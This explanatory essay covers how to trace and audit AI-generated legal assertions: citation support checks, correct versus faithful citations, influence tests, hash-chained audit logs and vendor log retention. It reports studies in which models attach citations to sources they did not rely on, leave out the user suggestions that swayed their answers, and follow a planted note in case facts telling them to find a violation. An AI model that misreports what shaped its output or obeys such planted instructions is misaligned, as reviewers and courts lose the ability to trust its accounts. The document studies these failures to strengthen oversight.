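If a support check returns only "yes", a reader can't see which words the software based its answer on. In *SEVA*, Yuan, Nian and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to match parts of the claim to parts of the source, mark each pair as a match or mismatch, explain its reasoning and name the type of error, such as a changed number or a widened scope of a finding.

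This is much closer to what an auditor needs, but the model was less accurate than a larger version of MiniCheck, a leading checker that returns only a label. Its F1 on the team's main benchmark was 69.0%, against 81.2% for MiniCheck. Yuan and colleagues attribute the gap to their smaller training set. When they trained a larger version of their model further on its weak points, it gained up to 15 points on one benchmark but lost 10 to 14 on another, so a firm would have to retest the model after each update.

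SEVA's alignments scored 0.997 out of 1 for quality, but the team used the same scoring formula to train the model, so the score doesn't establish that a lawyer would agree with the matches. Because GPT-5 invented explanations, a tool shouldn't save a supposed supporting passage until ordinary text matching has confirmed that the words are on the cited page. The lawyer can then read the assertion and the passage side by side and decide whether the passage supports the assertion.

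## Does a link to a supporting passage show where the assertion came from?

Even if a lawyer reads the cited passage and agrees that it supports the assertion, the model may have taken the assertion from somewhere else, such as its training data or the lawyer's own question. A trace could therefore mean either that the passage supports the assertion or that the model produced the assertion from that passage. HalluGraph's promised trail from assertions "back to source passages" sounds like a claim about origin, but the tool only compares texts.

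### Correct citations and faithful citations

The distinction comes from *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024). A citation is correct if the cited document supports the statement. It is faithful if the model also relied on that document to produce the statement. Formally, let A be the set of retrieved documents, s a statement in the answer and a the document it cites. The citation is faithful if

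1. a is in A,
2. a supports s, and
3. a had a causal influence on s.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing ESG Intelligence*, name the conditions existence, support and causality, and credit Wallat and colleagues. Existence has a narrower meaning here than in a database lookup, so a real case that the system never retrieved would fail this condition.

Suppose a model answers that the capital of Germany is Berlin and cites a document that says so. If the model got the answer from the document, the citation is faithful. If the answer came from the model's training and the model then found a document that supported it, the citation is what Wallat and colleagues call post-rationalized. The output is the same in both cases, so even a perfectly accurate support check can't distinguish them.

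They therefore propose indirect tests. If someone changes the relevant information in the cited document, the statement should change, or the model should fall back on other evidence or its memory. Adding an irrelevant document should not change which document the model cites. Failing such a test is evidence against faithfulness, but passing it doesn't prove that the model used the document.

### Moving a citation with a few words

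Wallat and colleagues tried the second test on Command R+, a model Cohere built for RAG. After the model answered a question from Wikipedia passages, they copied a short cited phrase from the answer, usually two to four words, into another passage and asked again. The model cited the altered passage for that phrase 57% of the time when the passage was relevant but previously uncited, and 12% of the time when it was random.

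*Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) repeated the experiment with a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B. In one case, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about him. Khan and Bhuyan then added four words of that answer to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon, although the Ledger article was still available. Citations switched in this way in 145 of 1,123 cases (13%) on Wikipedia-based questions and in 3% on questions based on web pages. Three versions of the model that other teams had trained to search and answer correctly did no better overall.

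The experiment also included a control, a second run without the planted words. In one variant, the phrase was added to a passage that the answer already cited for a different sentence. Without the planted words, the model cited that passage somewhere in its new answer 100% of the time, because the passages were chosen from those it was already citing. With them, it did so 79 to 90% of the time, so that high rate doesn't show that the planted words led the model to cite the passage.

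Khan and Bhuyan conclude that about one citation in seven on the Wikipedia questions is unfaithful. Their test does not establish this, because the model may well have used the Ledger article the first time, and the cartoon summary did contain some of the answer's words after the edit. Still, a citation that changes this easily is weak evidence of where the answer came from.

van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked for the cause inside another small model, Llama 3.1 8B. They ran simple factual questions with a relevant document and again with an irrelevant one. By copying internal values from one run into the other, they could see which parts of the model affected its tendency to cite. The decision depended heavily on whether the name in the question also appeared in the document. Strengthening the parts involved restored more than 90% of missing citations and hardly affected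 whether the answers were correct, so citing may be partly separate from answering.

The larger models in legal products may work differently. If they also choose citations by matching names, an entity-level check is a poor safeguard, because it approves citations the same way.

### Four ways to make a link

| Method | What the link can show | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| The model cites while writing | Which passage the model names as its source | Little beyond the answer itself |
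| Software matches passages afterwards | Support, if the match is right | A search and a support check for each assertion |
| The model selects passages before writing | Which text it had chosen to write from | An extra step and less freedom in the wording |
| Software removes a passage and runs the model again | Whether the answer depended on that passage | At least one more answer per passage |

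In *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation*, Saxena, Padia and colleagues (2025) compared citing while writing with matching sources to the text afterwards. Human reviewers found that every claim had proper support in 78% of the outputs with matched citations, compared with 69% when the model cited while writing. Saxena and colleagues recommend starting with matched citations in high-stakes work, but the gap is modest and the methods differ in more than timing. Some of the automatic scores are also hard to interpret. On one fact-checking data set, citing while writing scored 94% for correctness, which includes recall, but only 27% for coverage, which the paper defines in almost the same way as recall.

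Wallat and colleagues describe citations added after the answer is generated as unfaithful "by design", because the search for a supporting passage plays no part in producing the answer. The search may happen to find the passage the model used, but the link isn't evidence that it did. HalluGraph would have the same limit even if it saved the location of every match.

Matching an answer to its sources after it is written is also difficult. *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum* (2024) attributes failures partly to models counting shared words as support. A search for a single supporting passage can also fail if a sentence combines two sources. These problems are a good reason to select quotations first and write the answer from them.

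However, a model can select a quotation and then answer without using it. *Breaking the Chain* (2026) tests for this by having a model write an intermediate step, such as a checklist, and then editing that step so the correct final answer changes. Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026) report in *Cited but Not Consulted* that the final answers of twelve models often did not change. A law firm could run a similar test by changing the rent in a selected quotation from $4,000 to $5,000. If the model still answers $4,000, it isn't working from the quotation.

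Removal tests give more direct evidence of influence, but they can miss it when sources overlap. Suppose two retrieved opinions state the same rule, and either is enough for the model to answer correctly. Removing just one leaves the answer unchanged, so a test that removes one passage at a time detects no influence from either. *Shapley Context Pruning* (2026) warns that this kind of test is faster but less robust when supporting sentences are duplicated. This will happen often in case law, where courts constantly quote each other.

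The alternative is a Shapley value, which averages what a passage adds over every order in which the passages could arrive. In this example, each opinion adds 1 if it comes first and 0 if it comes second, so each gets a credit of 1/2. The price is many more runs. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) uses a rule of thumb for n documents:

number of runs = min(2^n, 10n)

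This requires 32 runs for five documents and 100 for ten. A firm could do this for one disputed answer, but hardly for every answer.

### Does the verdict depend on the named authority?

Sadhu and colleagues tested this in law by swapping the authority instead of removing it. For example, they kept the facts of a case the same but asked about a different article of the European Convention on Human Rights or a different contractual obligation. When told to name the governing authority, the seven models named the right one in 67 to 100% of their answers, but the verdict changed in only 43 to 50% of the contract cases.

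These figures are weaker evidence than they seem, because two authorities can lead to the same verdict. In the contract cases where the correct verdicts differed, the models changed theirs 50 to 67% of the time. But a model that considered each obligation properly and judged 70% of them correctly would change its verdict in

0.7² + 0.3² = 58%

of those cases, if its errors were independent. (The verdict changes when both judgments are right and when both are wrong.) There were also only twelve such cases per model.

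Another test replaced the name of a precedent with "Doe v. Roe" and left the surrounding text unchanged. The models chose a different holding at most 22% of the time. The text may have been enough to identify the holding, so this is hardly a failing. The experiments support the narrower conclusion that naming an authority doesn't prove the verdict depends on it.

### Can a model report what influenced its answer?

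Asking the model what it relied on would take less computation than running it again for every answer. *Did the Model Use That?* (Zhou, Sang and colleagues, October 2026) tested whether such reports are accurate. Each question came with outside information that pointed to a particular answer, such as a user's remark "I think the answer is X." The model had to end its reply with a line naming any information its answer depended on, or "none".

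The researchers then removed the information and asked the question four more times. They counted the information as influential if the model had originally given the suggested answer but gave it at most once in the four new runs. They counted it as non-influential if the model had not originally given that answer, or still gave it in at least three of the new runs. They did not score the remaining cases.

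An omission is a failure to name influential information, and a false attribution is a statement that credits non-influential information. The two error rates are

omission rate = omissions ÷ influential cases

false attribution rate = false attributions ÷ non-influential cases

Balanced accuracy is 1 minus the average of the false-attribution rate and the omission rate. A model that always answers "none" never makes a false attribution but omits everything, so it scores 0.5, the same as guessing.

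Eleven frontier models scored between 0.50 and 0.66 on 1,708 questions with user suggestions. Most rarely mentioned the suggestions that influenced their answers. Claude Opus 5.5 omitted 90% of these and GPT-6.1-sol omitted 83%. GPT-5 mini omitted only 29%, but it also credited 65% of the suggestions that had made no difference.

Zhou and colleagues then trained four smaller models on each model's own answers, changing only the final line of each answer to match the result of the removal test. The table shows error rates for user suggestions on a separate set of 105 trivia questions.

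| Model | Omissions, before → after | False attributions, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 100% → 14% | 1% → 14% |
| Qwen3-14B | 19% → 6% | 21% → 14% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 66% → 7% | 14% → 20% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B | 56% → 19% | 19% → 12% |

This is a big improvement, although two of the models made more false attributions than before. Results were also worse on the larger set, which includes questions about common misconceptions. On that set, the trained Qwen3-8B still omitted 32% of influential suggestions.

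The results for passages are more relevant to RAG. When a passage argued for a wrong answer, the untrained Qwen3-8B credited it in 98% of the cases where it influenced the answer, but also in 65% of those where it didn't. After training, these figures were 86 to 92% and 21 to 38%, depending on the training run. The training didn't help with notes in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model. When such a note supplied the answer, the trained model nearly always followed it, but credited it in only 2% of the cases where it influenced the answer. A legal tool's standing instructions could therefore shape an answer without appearing in its list of sources.

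The study used questions with short answers, and legal analysis may be harder to score. Information can also be "non-influential" even if the model used it. If the model can state what *Obergefell* held without the opinion, removing the opinion won't change its answer, even if the model used the opinion when it was provided.

Running the model again is still the better test. One extra run without the suggestion reproduced the study's labels with a balanced accuracy of about 0.97, though that figure is inflated because the run was one of the four used to set the labels. Zhou and colleagues recommend that a model's own statements complement such audits rather than replace them in high-stakes settings.

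### Following references from rule to rule

A legal answer often depends on several connected provisions. Ju and Lee (2026), in *Citation-Closure Retrieval and Per-Rule Attribution for Real-World Regulatory Compliance Question Answering*, studied this using twelve Korean documents, from statutes to a practical manual, mostly on publicly funded research. Answering a question about an allowable expense might require a duty from a statute, a condition from a decree and a limit from a notice. Citation closure means finding every provision the answer needs.

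The RefWalk system first turns the references between articles into a graph and labels each link with a type, such as citation, delegation or definition. For example, "as prescribed by the Presidential Decree" becomes a delegation link. Fixed rules can extract the links without a language model because the phrases used in legislation are highly standardized.

To answer a question, RefWalk finds articles with a similar meaning and adds articles one step away along citation or delegation links. It then ranks them all against three versions of the question: the original wording, a summary of its topic and conditions, and the two combined. An article's score is based on its best rank in any version:

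score = max [1 ÷ (60 + rank)]

An article that ranks first for the summary but poorly for the original wording therefore stays near the top, whereas an average would push it down.

The model must then write its answer as a list of rules, with the claims that come from each rule underneath it. On 231 compliance questions, this format raised the share of correct citations from 57% to 68% with the larger of two Qwen models. The share of required rules that the answers cited fell from 56% to 54%. Ju and Lee accept this drop because they consider a false citation worse than a missing one. That preference is reasonable for a brief, but in compliance advice a missing exception can be just as harmful.

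Finding all the rules remains difficult. RefWalk's top ten results contained the complete set for 46% of the questions, compared with 39% for a similar search without the graph. They contained it for only 10.5% of the hardest questions. The method also depends on standard reference phrases, which are less common in case law. In a lease, it could find the clause that suspends the rent after a fire only if a cross-reference connects that clause to the rent clause.

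Ju and Lee's format guarantees that every claim has a rule attached, which they describe as binding the claim to its source. But the model could still recall a claim from training and list it under a plausible rule. When Ju and Lee supplied all the correct articles along with closely related wrong ones, about 15% of the cited rules were wrong. Per-rule attribution is therefore a stricter form of citing while writing, and it needs the same tests of support and influence.

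### What filings and inquiries need

A court reading a brief needs to know whether the cited authority supports the proposition. For that purpose, it doesn't matter whether the drafter found the case before or after writing the sentence, and lawyers often write down a rule they know and then look for a case to cite. Opposing counsel can check support by opening the cited page, whereas checking whether the passage influenced the assertion requires access to the model. These are strong reasons to accept links added after the assertion is written.

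The main argument against these links is that a search for support tends to find passages that agree with the assertion. Given the sentence "The duty to pay is absolute", software may find a case about another lease that says the same thing and never look for an exception in the lease at issue. A link can also make readers less careful. Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Verified Misguidance*, found that 30.6% of citations from ten search-based models distorted their sources. Wallat and colleagues add that legal documents can be too complex for a simple check of support, so it helps to know how the model reached its answer.

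An assertion can be wrong even when its citation is faithful, meaning that the system relied on the source it cites. Lexis+ AI seems to have relied on the decision it cited when it presented the overruled *Casey* test as current law. For a filing, a link added after the assertion was generated is enough if a lawyer reads the passage and looks for contrary authority. The record should label the link as added afterwards so that nobody mistakes it for evidence of where the assertion came from.

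Finding the cause of an error takes more than a link to a supporting passage. Suppose an answer gives the rent as $4,500 when the signed lease says $4,000. The wrong figure appears both in an old draft in the firm's files and in the lawyer's question. Matching the answer against the files afterwards would point to the draft, and the firm might delete it without fixing the cause. A better approach is to run the model several times without the draft, several times without the figure in the question, and several times without either. The runs without either are needed because one source alone might be enough to produce the error.

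An instruction hidden in a document could also have caused the assertion. Sadhu and colleagues gave five models case facts containing a fake note that told them to find a violation, and the models did so in 73 to 96% of cases. They would have reached many of those verdicts anyway, but the note changed the verdict in 18 to 41% of cases. A link to a supporting passage wouldn't show that the note had influenced the model. The firm could check by removing the note and running the model again, if it had kept the original inputs and still had access to the same model.

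## What would a complete trace have to record?

A court filing and an inquiry into an error need different evidence, so a complete trace needs both a record for each assertion and a record of how the system produced the answer.

Some designs from outside law keep a record for each assertion. *ProvenanceTrace* (2026) describes a system for financial work and general questions that gives each claim a status, linked evidence and an owner. *Human-AI Co-Interpretation for Responsible AI* (2026) proposes a ledger with the claim's text, the exact location of each cited passage, and a status of supported, uncertain, unsupported or extrapolation. Legal work needs more fields because a passage can fully support an assertion but no longer be the law.

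The two tables below form a complete record of one assertion. **Everything in it is invented**, including the country of Norland, its court, the case, the software and the people.

### The assertion and its source

| Field | Question it answers | Invented entry |
|---|---|---|
| Text | What does the draft assert? | "In *Alder Press*, the Norland Court of Appeal held that a commercial tenant may withhold rent until the landlord makes a repair that the lease requires." |
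| Location | Where is the assertion? | Assertion 14, version 1; draft 3, section 2, second sentence |
| Use of the source | Does the draft quote, paraphrase or infer? | Paraphrase |
| Authority | What does the draft cite? | *Alder Press v. Quayside Estates*, 12 Nor. 345 (Ct. App. 2019) |
| Passage | Which words are supposed to support it? | Page 351: "A tenant who has given written notice of the defect may withhold rent until the landlord makes the repair that the lease requires." |
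| Copy | Which version did the system use? | Official report, corrected edition of 4 March 2020; retrieved 3 November 2026, 10:02 |
| Hash | Is a file produced later the same one? | 7c1e…90ab |
| Legal status | Is it still good law? | Citator found no negative treatment, 3 November 2026 |

The assertion needs an identifier as well as a location, because an editor may move the sentence to another section. The third field records whether the assertion is a quotation, a paraphrase or an inference, which determines how to check it. Software can search the source for a quotation word for word, while a paraphrase requires checking whether the source supports it. No passage will contain the conclusion of an inference, so the record has to list the premises.

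A hash is a short string a program computes from a file. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing a single comma gives a different one. If someone later produces a copy of *Alder Press*, anyone can compute its hash and check whether it matches the copy the system used.

If a copy of an opinion has no page numbers, the quoted words can serve as the locator. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) describes a system for UK legislation that stores a document identifier, the path to the section and a direct quotation with each rule it applies.

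### The process and the people

| Field | Question it answers | Invented entry |
|---|---|---|
| Request | What did the user ask? | "Can our client stop paying rent until the roof is fixed?" |
| Retrieval | What could the model see? | Ten passages with their scores, page 351 in third place; index snapshot of 1 November 2026; filter: public law and this client's files |
| Generation | What produced the wording? | Model M, version 4.2; prompt template 7; temperature 0.2; full output saved |
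| Link | How did the passage become attached to the assertion? | The model cited it while writing |
| Checks | What did software test, and how? | Existence lookup 3.0: found. Support check 2.1: score 0.62, cut-off 0.80, flagged |
| Reader | Who read the passage, and when? | J. Ortiz, associate, 3 November 2026, 14:20 |
| Decision | What did the reader conclude? | Support incomplete, because the court requires written notice |
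| Edit | What changed afterwards? | Version 2 adds "after giving written notice"; new support score 0.91; Ortiz approved version 2 at 14:31 |

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists four things a RAG record must capture: the prompt, the retrieved text, the prompt template and the model configuration. The configuration includes settings such as temperature, which controls how much the output varies between runs. For the retrieved text, the record should include the similarity scores and the access filter. The filter can explain why the system never found a relevant document.

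The same book recommends recording which model turned the documents into embeddings. If the firm switches embedding models, it can't compare old similarity scores with new ones.

The "link" field separates the two meanings of a trace, support and origin. The system in *Confidently Wrong* normally asks the model to cite a source for each rule. If the model omits the citation, software attaches the source closest in meaning. The record should mark such links as added afterwards.

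A reader couldn't interpret the support score of 0.62 without the tool's version and cut-off, since another checker might score the same sentence at 0.9. An approval also needs a version number, because if Ortiz had approved version 1 and a partner had then rewritten the sentence, her approval would not cover what the firm filed. *Human-AI Co-Interpretation for Responsible AI* proposes saving the first draft, the criticism of it and the revised draft for this reason.

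### What an entity check would have filled in

HalluGraph would extract two entities from version 1, Alder Press and the Norland Court of Appeal. Both appear in the opinion, so EG is 2/2. The composite is also 1.0 unless the tool extracts a relation that it can't match. The check would fill in part of one of the sixteen fields, the row for software checks, where it would record a pass. As with the "unless" clause in the Harbor Books lease, neither score reflects the missing condition. Saving the positions of the matches would only lead a reader to page 345, where the opinion names the parties and the court, but the rule is on page 351.

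A check built like TRACE-KG (Abolhasani et al.) could record the condition about written notice. TRACE-KG also logs every decision to merge two names into one entity, so if software wrongly treated two Westfield companies as one, a reviewer could find the merge in the log. But the fields for legal status, reader and decision would still be empty.

*GANDR* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the closest legal system. A language model drafts an answer with citations to the retrieved passages. In a separate session, the same model judges each claim against its cited passage without seeing the reasoning behind the draft. The user receives the answer and a list of the claims, each with its citation, a verdict and a reason.

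Two law-trained annotators checked 148 of these claims. The system had flagged 88% of the ones they considered under-supported, and 80% of its flags were correct. Its choice among four verdicts agreed only weakly with theirs, so a lawyer should treat "partial" and "unsupported" as much the same warning. The list is a good start on the assertion, source and check fields, but the published example does not record a source version or a human reader.

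### Assertions that no single passage can support

In the same example, the user asked whether a co-marketing agreement addresses ownership of intellectual property. GANDR answered that it doesn't and cited clause 9. The second session marked this claim as unsupported because clause 9 is about revenue sharing. The claim may well be true, but one clause can't show that no other clause addresses ownership. GANDR still delivered the answer, with a warning attached to the claim, because it withholds a draft only for formatting errors.

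A negative assertion needs a record of a search instead of a passage, and the ten passages that a RAG system retrieves would never be enough. Suppose the Norland brief says that no court has allowed a tenant to withhold rent without notice. The record should include the database and the period it covers, the date of the search, the exact terms and filters, the number of results, and which results someone read. This supports the statement "our search found no such decision". A lawyer has to judge whether the database is complete enough to also justify "no court has held".

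Other assertions rest on several authorities. Suppose *Alder Press* lets a tenant withhold rent, and a statute defines "tenant" to include a subtenant. Together they support the assertion that a subtenant may withhold rent, but neither does so alone, and a support check run on one passage at a time would reject both. In another brief, two decisions might each state the whole rule. The record should therefore mark each authority as necessary or an alternative, so that if a court overrules *Alder Press*, the firm can see whether the assertion still has support.

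An argument by analogy is meant to go beyond its sources. Suppose the firm argues that the rule in *Alder Press* should also apply when a landlord stops providing security guards. One passage supports the rule about repairs and a lease clause supports the duty to provide guards, but no passage supports extending the rule from repairs to guards. The record can cite both premises, label the conclusion an extrapolation, and state the similarity the lawyer relied on and any differences the lawyer considered. A support check will probably flag the conclusion as unsupported, which is correct.

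Finally, a source can change after the lawyer has used it. *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity* (de Martim, 2026) gives the example of Article 6 of Brazil's constitution, which lists social rights. An amendment added housing in 2000. If someone asks whether that right existed in 1999, the current text supports the wrong answer. The record therefore needs the date of retrieval, the period in which the version was in force, and the date of the events at issue.

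de Martim also separates the date on which a rule takes effect from the date on which the official system records it. A legislature might pass a law in 2027 that changes the rules for 2026. A brief from November 2026 could then have been right when the firm filed it and wrong a year later. The firm should add a new entry and leave the old one alone, since the old entry shows what the drafter could have known.

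Comparing hashes will reveal a change in a statute's text, but the law can change while the text stays the same. The wording of Brazil's presumption of innocence dates from 1988. Binding decisions in 2009, 2016 and 2019 each reversed the previous rule on whether a defendant can go to prison after losing a first appeal. A hash comparison would have missed all three. The firm has to check the legal status separately and record the date of each check.

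### Making later edits visible

After a complaint, someone at the firm might want to change the record so that Ortiz appears to have read page 351 before filing when she actually read it afterwards. A hash chain makes such a change detectable. It works like this:

1. The software writes the first event, adds a fixed starting value and computes a hash of the two together.
2. It writes the second event, adds the first event's hash and computes a new hash.
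3. It continues in the same way, so each hash depends on everything before it.
4. To verify the record, anyone can recompute the hashes from the beginning and compare them with the stored ones.

In symbols, with SHA-256 as the hash function,

hash of event n = SHA-256(event n + hash of event n − 1).

If someone changes the time in event 2, the event no longer matches its stored hash. If they also replace that hash, event 3's hash no longer matches, because it was computed from the old one.

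Someone who controls the whole file can get around this in two ways. They can alter a record and recompute every later hash so that the record passes, or they can delete the last few events, since the remaining ones still form a valid chain. The firm can guard against both by regularly sending the latest hash to an outsider, such as a timestamping service. An altered or shortened chain will no longer contain the hash that the outsider holds.

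A chain also can't correct an entry that was false from the start. If Ortiz clicks "read" without opening the page, the record will still pass verification.

### Two audit-trail systems and a shared vocabulary

*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, January 2026) proposes a hash-chained log that covers a model's whole life. Small programs attached to the training and serving software record technical events, such as a new model version or a changed prompt template. People add approvals, waivers and formal statements to the same log, with their reasons. An auditor can verify the chain and filter the log by model, dataset or deployment.

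Their main example is a bank whose chatbot steers a customer towards an unsuitable mortgage. The audit trail would record which model version and prompt were in use that day and who had approved them. In many organizations, that information is scattered across configuration files and emails.

Recording approvals next to technical events is the best idea in the design, and a law firm should copy it. However, the core fields identify only a model, a dataset and a deployment, not an assertion or a passage. The component that logs individual requests stores hashes of the question and answer, with at most a short preview. This protects confidential text, but nobody could use the log to trace one sentence of a brief unless the firm kept the full questions and answers elsewhere.

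Ojewale and colleagues built a working software library but report no speed measurements or trials with auditors. They also expect verification to reveal whether anyone has truncated the log, but a plain hash chain can't detect events missing from the end. They acknowledge that a trail gives the order of events and doesn't prove that one caused another.

*AuditWeave* (Nakrani, July 2026) is closer to what a lawyer needs because it starts from a single conclusion. It has six types of event: source, retrieval, transformation (a step that processes data), inference, decision and attestation (a human sign-off). Each event links back to the ones it depends on. In the Norland example, Ortiz's approval would link to the assertion, the assertion to the model's output, the output to the retrieved passages, and the passages to the opinion. A reviewer who selected the approval would get the whole sequence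 in order, with a note on whether the chain is intact.

Nakrani tested speed and the detection of tampering:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Recording one event | 22.42 microseconds, compared with 0.24 without the chain |
| Verifying 100,000 events | 1.21 seconds |
| Detecting an edited, moved, deleted or inserted event | 2,000 out of 2,000 |

The perfect detection rate follows from the mathematics of the chain, so it is less impressive than it looks. Nakrani fairly presents it as a check that the code works. The paper doesn't specify whether any of the 500 deletions removed the last event. It also doesn't test whether reviewers find the evidence for a conclusion faster or make fewer mistakes with the tool. AuditWeave's component for RAG records one question and its answer as a unit, so a firm would need to log eighteen separate decision events for an answer with eighteen assertions.

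Systems from different vendors can exchange such records only if they use a shared vocabulary. PROV, a World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) standard, provides one with three basic terms. An entity is a thing such as an opinion or a draft, a much broader meaning than in entity-level checks, which extract names and dates. An activity is something that happens to entities, such as a search or an edit. An agent is the person, organization or software responsible. *Compliance-by-Construction Argument Graphs* (2026) applies PROV to arguments drafted with AI, so that an auditor can find out which evidence supports a claim, which model version drafted it and who approved it.

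PROV can also record that one entity "was derived from" another. If software found a passage only after the model had written the sentence, a record that the sentence was derived from that passage would be false. PROV also doesn't protect a record from tampering, so the firm would have to add a hash chain or something similar.

### What the record costs

At AuditWeave's speed, recording eighteen assertions with ten events each would take about 4 milliseconds. Most of the effort goes into producing content worth recording. GANDR costs 3.0 to 3.3 times as much to run as a single model that drafts in the same format and checks itself. If a lawyer takes five minutes to read each cited passage, eighteen assertions take an hour and a half.

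Evidence of what influenced an answer takes even more work to produce. In *ProvenAI*, Faizan and Alharthi (2026) propose that a record list which documents were retrieved, which were cited and which influenced the answer, along with the method used to measure influence. Measuring influence takes about eleven model runs per question when ten documents are retrieved. They turned the influence test off when they ran their system on 7,405 questions.

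Their one detailed example shows why the record should include the method. Asked whether two filmmakers had the same nationality, the model cited the two correct documents. The influence test labelled one of these a "hallucinated citation" and found seven influential documents that the answer didn't cite. The test measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how much the answer's words and citations change when a document is removed. The average over the ten documents was 0.97, so every document must have scored at least about 0.7. Removing the document behind the "hallucinated citation" therefore also changed the answer a lot, though less than removing the others did. A reader who saw the label without the method would probably conclude that the model had ignored the document.

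Faizan and Alharthi themselves warn that users may treat a detailed trace as proof that the answer is correct.

### Why the firm has to save the original output

Saving the inputs is not enough for a complete trace, because running the model again may give a different result. Qian and colleagues ran each of their 185 questions five times. GANDR answered 70.8% of the questions correctly with valid citations on the first run, but only 46.0% had correct, equivalent and properly cited answers in all five runs. About a third of the first-run successes (1 − 46.0/70.8 = 35%) therefore did not meet this standard across all five runs.

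Stronger models are more stable. With GPT-5.4, the figures were 80.0% and 76.2%, so only about 5% of the first-run successes later failed. These tests used a temperature of 0.7, and a lower setting would probably reduce the variation further. But "equivalent" only means that the answers reached the same conclusion, so the wording, which is what a court reads, could still differ each time.

Reruns also depend on things a firm doesn't control. The vendor may withdraw the model, or an update may replace the search index, as happened to the first Ukrainian citation graph. The firm needs a saved copy to establish what the system wrote on 3 November, because a rerun can only show how the system tends to behave.

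### Sources that the firm can't copy

If an opinion comes from a subscription database, the firm may not have the right to copy the whole document into its record. AuditWeave allows the record to hold the document's hash instead. Anyone who later obtains the file can compare its hash with the recorded one to confirm that it is the same document.

This works only if the publisher still has that exact file. If the publisher adds a summary or changes the layout, the hash changes even though the court's words haven't. The trace should also store the supporting passage as plain text, which takes little space and lets a reader compare it with any other copy of the opinion. An opponent without a subscription could then read the passage too.

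Vendors may also refuse to reveal their prompts or retrieval logs. Ojewale and colleagues suggest signed pointers for such cases. The vendor keeps the full log and gives the firm a digitally signed reference to the relevant entry in it, with a hash and a few harmless details such as the model version. In a dispute, the vendor can show the entry to an auditor, who can confirm that nobody has altered it. This seems a fair compromise, although it depends on the vendor keeping the log and staying in business.

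### What legal research products keep

Vendors often use "audit log" for a narrower kind of record. Harvey, which sells an AI assistant to law firms, provides an audit log of logins, document downloads and access to projects. A sample entry in Harvey's *Query Audit Logs* contains the type of event, the user, the time, an IP address and the browser. Anthropic offers organizations that use its Claude models an audit log covering 180 days. It includes identifiers for chats but not their content, which customers export separately. These logs help customers find out who opened a file, but not why an assertion is in a draft.

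Harvey exports questions and answers through a different service. The sample record in Harvey's *History Exports* includes the full question and response, the user, the time and a number for the client and matter. It lists the source only as "Files". An older version of the export lists file names. The sample record has no field for the supporting passage, the retrieved set, the model version or a reviewer's decision.

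Harvey suggests that customers use the source and response fields to "trace how the AI formulated its answer", but a source entry of "Files" doesn't show how the answer was formulated. The export also links to the original conversation, where a user may find more if the conversation still exists.

Westlaw's Deep Research, an AI agent that writes research reports, records more about its sources. According to Thomson Reuters' *Run a Deep Research query*, a user who selects a citation sees the supporting snippet and a link to the full document, and can download the report. Each report also has a log of the questions explored, sources consulted and conclusions reached, according to Thomson Reuters' *What is Deep Research?* These records cover most of the source fields and some of the process fields.

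But Thomson Reuters doesn't explain whether software records each step as it happens or the model writes the log itself. A buyer should ask, because the models in Zhou and colleagues' tests were poor at reporting what influenced them.

For negative assertions such as "no court has held", an ordinary search history may be more useful than the AI features. Thomson Reuters' *Use History to track and resume your research* states that Practical Law, the company's research service, keeps searches for twelve months with the filters and the number of results. The company's *Westlaw Australia Guide* (2023) describes a similar history that users can filter by client and download. A lawyer could attach the downloaded history to the assertion and note which results she read.

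The main weakness of all these histories is that they can be deleted. In Canada, LexisNexis deletes conversations with its AI assistant after 90 days, or sooner if the user deletes them. LexisNexis' *Lexis+ with Protégé* gives the same period for results from documents that British customers upload to its Vault. Thomson Reuters lets each customer set a retention period for its CoCounsel assistant, but users can delete their own prompts and content at any time. Harvey's *Workspace History* explains that administrators can also let users delete their history.

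A chat history can't serve as an audit trail by itself if a lawyer can delete the conversation that led to a mistake, though there are good reasons to let users delete confidential material. Supervisors may also have no access to the history. At the legal research service Law Cyborg, the owner of a firm's account can't view other users' conversations, according to the service's *Using Chat History*.

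If a firm files a brief in January and the other side challenges it in June, a history kept for 90 days will have been deleted. The firm has to export the conversation and the supporting passages by the time it files, record who read them and what they decided, and store everything in a log that its users can't edit. Harvey already advises customers to keep copies of its audit logs in their own systems.

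## Can a tool's report stand in for a lawyer's own verification?

A lawyer who signs a brief has to open the cited authorities even if a checking tool has examined every citation and flagged none, because American and English judges have repeatedly held signers responsible for what they file. The tool's report can still matter in a dispute, as evidence of what the lawyer did before signing and what she knew.

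### The duties behind a signature

Most US states base their professional rules on the Model Rules of the American Bar Association (ABA). Rule 1.1 requires competence, including the thoroughness and preparation that the work reasonably needs. Rule 3.3, on candor, forbids a lawyer from knowingly making a false statement of law to a court and requires her to correct a material one she has already made. Rules 5.1 and 5.3 require managers and supervisors to make reasonable efforts to ensure that colleagues, staff and outside contractors meet the same standards.

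Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who signs and files a paper in a federal trial court certifies that its legal arguments are based on existing law or on a serious argument for changing it. She certifies this to the best of her knowledge, after "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances".

That phrase leaves some room for software. A lawyer who ran a citation check has made more of an inquiry than one who didn't, but looking up case names isn't an inquiry into what the cases hold. In *Medical Buyer's Group v. Pence*, a federal court in Georgia applied Rule 11 to briefs that cited nonexistent cases and a real case that didn't support the point. According to the *AI Sanction Cases Archive* (2025), the court publicly admonished the lawyer and awarded the other side $10,000 in fees. Conley (2025) thinks Rule 11 is less likely to apply to a lawyer whose careless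 use of AI led her to miss a subtle argument. That seems right, since a judge can spot a fake case more easily than a missing argument.

### How much review does ABA Formal Opinion 512 require?

In Formal Opinion 512, issued in July 2024, the ABA's ethics committee wrote that the amount of checking generative AI requires depends on the tool and the task. A tool designed for legal practice, or for a discrete task such as generating ideas, "may require less independent verification or review", particularly if the lawyer's past experience gives her a reasonable basis for relying on it.

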